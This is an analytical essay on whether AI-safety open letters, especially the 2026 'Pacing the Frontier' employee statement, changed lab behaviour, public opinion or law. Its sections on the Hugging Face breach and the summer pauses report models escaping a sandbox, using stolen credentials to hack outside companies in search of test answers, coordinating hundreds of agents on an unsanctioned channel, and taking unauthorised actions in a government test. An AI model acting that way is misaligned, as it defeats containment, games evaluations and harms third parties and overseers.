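| Letter | Signers can stop work or leave | Narrow demand | One decision-maker | Short deadline | Outside power | Signers got what they wanted |
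|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Helped | Yes |
| H5N1 flu, 2012 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Helped | Yes |
| KAIST, 2018 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Yes, an assurance |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | None | Mostly |
| OpenAI staff, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helped | Mostly |
| Not for Private Gain, 2025 | No | Yes | Nearly | Partly | Helped | Mostly |
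| We Will Not Be Divided, 2026 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Opposed | Little |
| Google classified work, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Opposed | No |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Mostly no | Partly | No | Yes | None | No |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Some could | No | No | No | None | Asked nothing specific of labs |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Mostly no | No | No | No | None | No |

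A narrow demand and a short deadline probably help, because they make it harder for a decision-maker to agree in principle and then do nothing, but they weren't enough in 2026. Whether one person could make the decision doesn't explain which letters worked either. The DNA moratorium succeeded even though it depended on laboratories in many countries, and Pichai didn't refuse the Pentagon even though he could have done so by himself.

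The position of the most powerful outsider best distinguishes the letters that worked from the two that failed. NIH, the attorneys general and Microsoft wanted roughly what the signers wanted. In the KAIST and Maven cases, no powerful outsider was ready to punish the institution for giving in, whereas in both failures one was. Where no outsider helped, the signers needed something of their own to withhold, such as their collaboration or their labour.

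By these standards the pause letter had poor prospects. Its signers had a deadline and a fairly specific demand, but hardly any of them could stop a large training run, and they needed every leading lab to agree. No government was willing to impose the moratorium if the labs refused. The superintelligence statement met none of the conditions, and the fifteen employees of leading labs who signed it couldn't have stopped much of the labs' work by leaving.

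Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who signed the one-sentence extinction statement, could have done for AI roughly what Berg's committee did for recombinant DNA, but the statement didn't name any experiments to defer or propose a meeting to decide what came next.

Even a letter that met every condition might not have stopped a training run. Training larger models is the AI labs' main business, and none of the successful letters required a company to give up its main business. The biologists postponed some of their experiments, Google let one contract lapse while bidding for a bigger one, and OpenAI kept its ability to raise money from investors. Perhaps only OpenAI's board faced a demand as large as stopping a training run, and it gave in only when it was about to lose the whole company.

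### How far eight cases can be trusted

These eight cases were hand-picked. Letters tend to become famous because something happened afterwards, and there must be many others that managers ignored and everyone forgot. The two failures are hardly independent, since both involved Google employees and the Pentagon within three months. Anyone scoring a case also knows how it ended, and may see a demand as narrower because it succeeded.

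With so few cases, a pattern can easily appear by chance. Suppose five conditions had no influence on whether a letter worked, and each was present in six of the eight cases at random. There are 28 ways to choose six cases out of eight, so each condition would have a 1 in 28 chance of matching the six successes exactly. The chance that at least one would match is about 17%. Allowing "partly" as a score, or combining two conditions after looking at the results, makes a good match even more likely.

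The most informative comparison is probably between Google in 2018 and in 2026, because the customer was the same and the staff's objections were similar. Much else had changed, including the job market, Google's internal communications and the legal and contract terms its rivals had accepted. Google's fear of being treated like Anthropic is the most likely explanation for the different result. But Google has not said so, and it had already dropped its promise not to build weapons, so it might have signed without any threat.

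## Did the 2026 statement by lab employees change anything?

"Pacing the Frontier", which lab employees signed in July 2026, did not ask their companies to slow down, and no company has said it slowed down because of the statement. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, but both had just lost control of AI agents during security tests, which explains the pauses better. The statement is more clearly linked to Anthropic's September promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

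### A request to Washington

*Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July with more than 1,100 signatures. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said society "may need the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

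One such tool would let inspectors check what a lab's chips have been doing. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points to research suggesting that someone with enough information can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly. An inspector could then rerun a sample of the work a lab had reported and catch a false report.

The signers wanted these tools ready in case somebody needed them. Peter Wildeford, who heads policy at the AI Policy Network and had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

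Some very senior lab employees signed the statement, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, including Ilya Sutskever, according to Willison (2026).

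Dean Ball signed the 2026 statement as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He had objected to the 2025 superintelligence statement because it demanded a prohibition without explaining how one would work. He supported the new statement because it asked for that explanation first. He wrote that he didn't know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for doing it "would be negligent".

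Andrew Trask counted the signers from three companies on the evening of 28 July and compared them with the number of employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares probably understate support among the people who build models, since LinkedIn's figures also include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. They are still far below the 97% of OpenAI's staff who threatened to leave in 2023. If every signer at OpenAI had resigned, the company would have lost some important researchers but still had about 10,000 employees.

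### Signing what the employer already supports

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, the first leading lab to do so. Anthropic employees who signed in July were therefore repeating the company's own position, and its chief executive signed too.

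Signing a statement is weak evidence of commitment when the signer's employer agrees with it, because an employee who would resign over the issue and one who only wants to agree with management can both sign without risk. The earliest signers did take some risk, because they signed before the companies had publicly endorsed the statement, and about a quarter of them withheld their names. Employees of Google and Meta may have had more to fear, since only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have endorsed it. This could be one reason a smaller share of Google DeepMind's staff signed, though perhaps the organisers reached fewer of them.

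At Anthropic, the opposite worry is that people signed to please Amodei. But nine in ten employees didn't sign, so any pressure to sign can't have been very strong.

OpenAI's endorsement also committed it to very little. The company wrote that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The 2023 pause letter had quoted almost the same phrase from OpenAI and answered, "That point is now." Three years later, OpenAI had still not said how anyone would recognise that point.

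The signatures also let researchers at rival labs see that many of their counterparts shared the worry. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. He also hoped labs would start designing ways to slow down before the government became involved, which is more than the statement asked of them.

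### Why the wording was soft

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement was progress but still "softpedaling". He reviewed it clause by clause, and Mowshowitz replied to him.

Soares began with the opening line, where the signers say that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He pointed out that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is nearer 2% or 90%. If engineers disagreed that much about a bridge's safety, he wrote, someone would close it at once, without first praising the commutes it could offer.

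He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". A politician might take it to mean the current problem of models escaping from their test environments, while some signers meant the risk that future AI might replace humanity. He saw little use in promising better security and oversight, because he doubted either could restrain a machine rapidly improving itself. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

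Mowshowitz agreed that this sentence was better and was sad that the drafters hadn't used something like it. But he thought many signers would not have signed a statement that included the word "stop". He argued that the statement was deliberately ambiguous, which let people support preparations without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether to act yet. He also defended security and oversight as necessary, even if they would not be enough.

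Mowshowitz is probably right about the number of signers. It's hard to imagine both companies endorsing Soares's version on the day it came out. But the soft wording seriously weakened the statement as a way of influencing the labs. OpenAI could endorse all of it and still start a larger training run the next day, because it included no action for the labs to take.

### Why a lab that agrees may still race

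Competition can keep labs racing even when all of them would prefer to slow down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple example with two labs, each can pace its work or race. The invented numbers below show how well one lab does in each case, and the other lab's situation is the same.

| | The other lab paces | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab paces | 3 | 0 |
| This lab races | 4 | 1 |

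A lab gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing if the other lab paces, and 1 by racing and 0 by pacing if the other lab races. Each lab therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paced. Their managers could sincerely sign a statement in favour of pacing without changing any of these numbers.

A penalty for racing could change the labs' incentives. Without a penalty, racing is worth exactly 1 more than pacing whatever the other lab does, so any penalty above 1 would make pacing the better choice. For example, if a government took 2 from any lab that raced, racing would bring 2 instead of 4 against a lab that paced, and minus 1 instead of 1 against a lab that raced. Pacing would still bring 3 and 0.

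The penalty must also be applied reliably. If inspectors caught only 40% of the labs that raced, a penalty of 2 would reduce a racing lab's payoff by only 0.8 on average, and a lab would still do better by racing. This is why the signers asked for technical tools as well as rules.

Labs might manage to pace without a government if they expected to face the same choice many times. Suppose each lab paces until the other races, and then races for good. If there is a 50% chance of another round after each one, a lab that keeps pacing can expect a total payoff of 6, while one that races from the start can expect 5. If the chance is only 20%, the totals are 3.75 and 4.25, so racing is better. A lab that thinks the first company to automate AI research will win outright has little reason to care about later rounds. Each lab must also be able to see what the other is doing, or it won't know when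 its rival has started to race.

### The Hugging Face breach and the summer pauses

On 21 July, a week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment sealed off from the open internet, while it was measuring their hacking skills. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. Nolan explains that they used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems and look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and called in law enforcement days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. The models also hacked Modal Labs.

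*Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) summarises the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had learned to talk to one another on a message board that nobody had intended for them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI shut down the research model and paused some training. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test.

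Some people in the industry credited the statement with the pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, asking, "Pacing the frontier success story?" But Roon added that next time labs should act "before there's any absurd loss of control events", which suggests that he too thought the incidents had prompted the pauses.

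The timing also suggests that the incidents, more than the statement, led OpenAI to pause. The day after the statement appeared, Mowshowitz wrote that Altman had already described a partial halt at OpenAI on a recent podcast. Altman said that the breach had forced the company to pause, and called it the first he had felt "viscerally". According to Nolan, OpenAI had a two-week pause in August, though it isn't clear whether Altman was describing the start of that pause or an earlier one. OpenAI's managers had helped with the statement's wording before it came out, so it could have made the decision a little easier, but the breach would have been reason enough by itself.

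Nolan writes that the incidents prompted the statement too. If so, they caused both the statement and the pauses, and one could easily mistake the pauses for an effect of the statement. But the incidents may not fully explain the statement. A week is a short time to agree on a text with people at several rival companies, so the organisers had probably started before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

When Anthropic announced its pause, it wrote that senior leaders and many employees had signed the statement, and that it would say more "in the coming weeks" about how it would contribute to coordinated pacing. But it gave the incidents as its reason for pausing. It had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, long before anyone could sign the statement.

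OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, also in response to an incident. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

An incident works a little like the penalty in the two-lab game. It exposes a lab to lawsuits, angry customers and government intervention, and the risk is greatest for the lab that caused it. Pausing until engineers have fixed the problem can then be in that lab's interest, even if its rivals carry on. But once the problem is fixed, the lab has the same reasons to race as before. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted pacing that was "predictable, verifiable", not a series of "ad hoc decisions".

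### Why Anthropic held back Mythos in April

Anthropic had shown restraint before either the breach or the statement. On 7 April it revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited security flaws in widely used software, including flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anyone with access to such a model could have used it to attack companies that had not yet fixed them. Even in September, Anthropic offered the Mythos version of its newer model, Fable 5.1, only to organisations it had approved.

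The employees' statement can't have caused a decision made almost four months earlier. The superintelligence statement came out half a year before the decision, but it had nothing to do with selling a model that was good at hacking. The model's abilities are enough to explain the decision. Anthropic's own tests had shown what an attacker might do, so no accident had to happen first.

After that, the government also began to hold models back. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls. Officials made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and restrict some versions of it. Neither company chose these measures, so the measures aren't evidence that lab leaders had become more cautious.

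### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's part in it

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly. He took his title from the employees' statement and linked to it, but gave two other reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, which had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly behaved, could do catastrophic damage. He thought that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

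Amodei still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. His question was "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believed that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

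This answers Altman's question about what happens after six months better than the pause letter did. It also gives labs a reason to keep training, because Amodei thinks researchers learn most from powerful models. By "pacing" he means taking enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm that it is safe, without halting training or technical progress.

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, added more steps and a proposal for legislation. In both essays, Anthropic promised to do much less than he wanted from everyone.

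| Subject | What Anthropic does by itself | What Amodei asks of governments and other labs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Gives them access like an employee's | A legal requirement for every leading lab |
| Using a new model to improve its successors | Waits 14 days, as an experiment | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend |
| Training the next model | Delays the start by at least six weeks | Power to block models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards |
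| Coordination | Offers to take part | Common standards and limits in democracies, and talks with China |

The promise about evaluators has the clearest link to the employees' statement. In the passage that mentioned the signatures, Anthropic said it would soon explain how it meant to contribute, and Amodei's essay followed less than two weeks later. But Amodei had signed the statement himself, and his company had wanted a way to coordinate since June, so he may have been carrying out a plan he would have adopted anyway. When the person who makes a decision also signs the letter, it's very hard to tell whether the letter influenced him or he already held that view.

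Altman replied within hours, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*) and made no promises. He had also agreed that labs should slow down when he signed the pause letter, again without promising anything, and had then trained a model about twenty times the size of GPT-4.

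Altman's reply is good evidence for what Amodei calls the "race to the top". In his November essay, Amodei gave an example from recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he wrote, those companies usually become more interested in the practice. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answered that Anthropic's example also leads others to race towards superintelligence, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". Both effects are plausible. OpenAI copied the least demanding promise, and no company has announced that it will copy the delay in training.

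Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to develop their products more slowly could look like an illegal cartel. Amodei therefore wanted a narrow waiver that would let American labs discuss safety limits with one another. Constantin points out that Europe has had no equivalent since 2004, when the EU abolished individual exemptions.

### Are evaluators with desks at Anthropic independent?

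The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, as Vonk describes, and a contract giving them the right to publish their findings. Anthropic can remove details sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but it can't remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and examine how it trains its models, including unfinished ones.

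Dave Karpf, a critic who has long studied technology executives' manifestos, thought that placing evaluators inside Anthropic would fail. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) attacked Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who also work inside the companies they oversee. Banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are large, whereas Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argued that an evaluator earning a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn would eventually apply to join them. If Anthropic's funders matched its staff salaries, the evaluators would have a reason to please those funders. He compared the arrangement with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

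Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but objects that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in February supports the second objection. The first has been less convincing since November, because a late start on the next model doesn't obviously benefit the company that is ahead.

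The early results from the evaluators are mixed. METR published a finding that Anthropic was improving its models almost twice as fast with AI's help, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. But this was not very embarrassing for Anthropic, which was telling investors much the same. A better test would be a report that Anthropic had broken one of its own rules, published while the company was trying to launch a model.

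OpenAI's plan would face a similar test because, whatever access their contract gives them, evaluators depend on employees who feel free to tell them where to look. The disputed dismissals in October may have made OpenAI's staff more wary of talking to METR.

### Fourteen days and six weeks

The waiting period, one of the steps in the November essay, is less important than it sounds. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals.

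In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposed that six more generations of models would pass before AI escaped human control. The shorter wait, 14 days per generation, would then delay that by 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but now thought slowing to 85 was a closer comparison.

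Even 84 days overstates the delay, as Häggström recognised, because he assumed that all progress would stop during each wait. Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose that model makes them 1.8 times as fast as they would be without AI, and the new one would make them twice as fast. Waiting 14 days would then lose them about a day and a half of work at the new model's speed. (The speeds are invented, though the second is close to METR's estimate.) The wait would matter much more if a new model were far better at research than the last, which is the situation Amodei fears, but it would also give evaluators two weeks to discover how much better the model was.

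Delaying the next model is a bigger step. Anthropic put off its pretraining from November to January, and Amodei says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's latest figure has it, a rival's models could finish tasks about 30% longer after six weeks.

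Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of safety". *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to safety projects. It also found and repaired over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These steps took real resources, and they fit well with the reason Amodei gave.

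In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Archimedes asked whether the pause was "safety-washing". He or she suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and needed its chips for the later stages of their training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

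A blog post isn't enough to answer Archimedes's question. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, its researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models. If Anthropic did the same, the delay would have slowed one model much more than the company as a whole. Anthropic's evaluators could check whether it had scheduled the run for November and what it used the chips for instead. Until they publish an answer, the delay passes the cost test only provisionally.

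It also isn't clear how much credit the employees deserve. Amodei doesn't mention them as a reason for the delay, and by November he was also responding to a public resignation, METR's figures and critics who called his company unsafe. He announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic raised its $81 billion. The statement gave labs a respectable word for slowing down, which may have helped, but nobody has described a meeting, memo or argument in which the statement changed the date.

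### Should a lab wait for the others?

Anthropic takes small steps alone and will take larger ones if other labs must take them too. This conditional pause follows from the two-lab game, in which a lab that slows down alone gets nothing. Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his one exception, which is that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

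Häggström rejects the condition. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He belongs to a camp that wants labs to stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA). Scott Alexander argued against this position in the autumn, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, disputed his argument.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, used numbers to defend Anthropic. If Anthropic thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it stays in the lead but only 60% if someone else leads, stopping alone would make things worse. One counterargument is that a dramatic stop might persuade governments and rivals to slow down too. If a general slowdown raised the chance of a good outcome to 95% (an invented figure), Anthropic should stop only if it thought there was at least a 57% chance that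 the others would follow.

That is a high threshold, and nothing in the labs' record suggests they would meet it. But the calculation depends on Anthropic's belief that it is much more careful than its rivals. People at OpenAI or xAI could believe the same of their own labs, and then every lab would have a good argument for staying in the race. If Anthropic thought it would do only slightly better than the others, say 65% against 60%, a 15% chance of them following would be enough.

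### Have the labs released models more slowly?

Model launches showed no slowdown through November. OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 in July to GPT-6 by September, but then cancelled GPT-6.1 because of how it behaved in tests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June and had Fable 5.1 on sale by early September. According to the company's announcement, it released Fable 5.2 about ten weeks later, on 9 November. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis.

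The Straits Times reports that Anthropic recently paused general releases of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one, but it doesn't give dates. The release pause may have fallen between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, or begun after 9 November. Either way, customers had three versions of Fable in about five months.

Counting launches is a crude measure, since a company can release many small updates while holding back its best work. But METR's tests of model capabilities don't show a slowdown either. The doubling time it reported on 20 November is about half the seven months it measured in early 2025. The delay to Anthropic's next model could not have affected either measure, because customers would not have seen that model until well into 2027.

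## Did the letters work through public opinion and law instead?

Several European leaders and a US senator have quoted the letters. But most of the laws and summits that the organisers point to were already under way, and Americans were wary of AI before the first letter came out. Two laws, one European and one Californian, bind the leading labs today, and neither limits how powerful a model a lab may train.

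### The case for writing to lawmakers

People who defend the letters say they should be judged by their effect on public opinion and law, not by what the labs did. A lab in a race can't safely stop by itself, but a government can stop every lab at once. Politicians seldom take on a rich industry unless voters care about the problem and experts have said it is real, and a letter with thousands of names can help with both. On this view, the pause letter succeeded if it got lawmakers' attention, even though every lab ignored its request.

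The organisers have said roughly this. A year after the pause letter, Aguirre was asking lawmakers to impose safety "from the outside". Yoshua Bengio gave a more democratic reason for signing the 2025 statement, which Hardin quotes: the public needs "a much stronger say" in decisions about the future. Many of the early signers who spoke to the MIT students in 2023 also had regulators or the public in mind.

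### Who noticed the pause letter?

The pause letter got the attention of pollsters and lawmakers. YouGov soon asked Americans about the pause, and in one version of the question told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. A U.S. senator asked Sam Altman about it when Altman testified under oath. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act responded with their own open letter. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they asked for a world summit.

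It's harder to say how much of the attention the letter caused. OpenAI had launched GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date, and ChatGPT less than four months earlier. Newspaper stories and web searches about AI would have multiplied that spring anyway, so even a sharp rise in late March would be weak evidence of the letter's effect.

One pair of surveys comes close to a before-and-after test. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and 55% said yes. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question after the letter, and 70% said yes. The difference is large, but polls with different samples can differ by several points even on the same day, and GPT-4 also came out between the two surveys. Support for regulation was already high before the letter,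 with 82% of adults in favour of government regulation of AI in a November 2022 Harris poll for the research company MITRE.

Rethink Priorities also tested support for the pause itself and found 51% in favour. YouGov had found 58% to 61%, depending on the wording. The Rethink Priorities question said only that "some" technology leaders had signed and added that others disagreed. YouGov's long list of signers may explain the gap of seven to ten points, but other differences between the surveys may be responsible instead, since 60% still supported the pause in a YouGov version that also included a short argument against it.

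### The poll behind the 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of Americans with its superintelligence statement. The two results it promoted most were that 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, and that 5% wanted it built as fast as possible.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's own report, explains where the numbers come from. The firm questioned 2,000 U.S. adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. People first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description told them that many researchers think such systems could follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. It also said that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme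 risks. They rated reasons for and against building it, and gave their view of how its development should proceed:

| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Somewhere in between | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |

(The remaining 4% fit none of these groups.)

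The 64% is a fair summary of the first two rows, although people in the first want a permanent ban and those in the second agree with the signers about safety. The institute's press release was less fair in calling the 5% support for "the current status quo of unregulated development", because building AI through normal business processes, which 11% chose, is also the status quo. Max Tegmark went further and said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure that includes that 11% and everyone who was undecided.

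The poll also asked about several policies one at a time. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. But regulating AI "like software", a far lighter approach, was more popular than the pause. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was their most popular option, so some of them must have supported both. People often agree with any policy that sounds reasonable when pollsters ask about each one separately, so the percentages come out high.

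Independent polls confirm that few Americans want AI developed quickly. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place, while 16% were opposed. The survey took place in the summer of 2025, more than two months before the statement. In a Gallup survey, 9% wanted the government to put fast development ahead of safety rules. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which about 20% of voters chose rapid advancement, but the question gave them a reason to choose it, which was to stay ahead of countries like China.

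These polls show much less support for a prohibition. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options on the pace of development in September 2026, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concluded that month that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that required safeguards were more popular than either a ban or no regulation.

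### Did the letters change anyone's mind?

The institute's poll can't show whether the statement changed public opinion, because the pollster finished the interviews more than two weeks before the statement came out. Comparing polls from different years is more useful, though it requires some care.

Americans may be no more likely to think AI is developing too fast than they were in 2023. The share who said so was 49% in 2023, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, and 64% in September 2026, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). But 19% of people in the first survey said they were uncertain, and almost nobody in the second did. Among those who gave an opinion, the share rose only from about 60% to about 65%, and the surveys' different wording could easily account for that.

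Gallup (2026) found that attitudes towards AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026. If the 2023 letters frightened people, that fear doesn't seem to have lasted.

Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The superintelligence statement was published between those polls, but much else happened in that period, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) connects the rise with fears about jobs and education. By late September 2026 the share was 53%, little changed since March despite the Hugging Face breach, the employees' statement and Jacob Coxon's resignation. People could become more afraid of extinction without expecting more harm in daily life. But if a summer in which AI agents escaped didn't raise this share,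 it's doubtful that a one-sentence statement had raised it the year before.

So the organisers mostly wrote down what many people already thought. That can still help a politician who wants to know whether voters and experts agree, but it isn't the same as persuading voters.

Even firm public opinion may not produce a law. Ortutay and Sanders report that about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, and that only about half of Democrats and Republicans think their own party is better on the issue, so a voter who wants AI slowed down may not know whom to vote for. Two thirds of adults disapprove of how Donald Trump has handled AI, but he has continued to oppose a slowdown.

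### The measures the organisers list

In March 2024, Aguirre named President Biden's executive order on AI, the summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the EU's AI Act as achievements of the previous year. He presented them as part of the response to the alarm, though he didn't say outright that the letter had caused them.

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 100 trillion trillion calculations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4's training, to share the results of safety tests, and to report large clusters of computers. The pause letter had similarly called for regulators to track powerful AI systems and large pools of computing power. But Biden could have signed much the same order without the letter, because researchers had discussed tracking compute for years, and the White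 House had published a blueprint for AI rights in October 2022 and secured voluntary promises from the labs in July 2023.

Trump revoked the reporting rule on 20 January 2025. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass its threshold, xAI's Grok-3, came out the following month.

The link to the Bletchley summit is stronger. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, and quoted the statement in full in a speech on 26 October, the week before the summit. So he knew of the statement and found it useful, but he might have held the summit anyway. His government had announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models in April, and on 24 May he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who all later signed the statement. That meeting may have influenced him more than their signatures did.

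Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed to cooperate on safe AI, but the declaration has no legal force. The British institute that grew out of the taskforce was the more lasting result. It tests new models, including the Claude model that misbehaved during one of its exercises in 2026, but it cannot stop a release.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter, and in December 2022 the member governments agreed to extend it to general-purpose models. The twelve parliamentarians who answered the letter promised rules tailored to the most powerful of these models, and the final law contains such rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address in September 2023. The letters probably strengthened the case for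 covering large models, but ChatGPT probably did more, because legislators had by then used it or heard about it.

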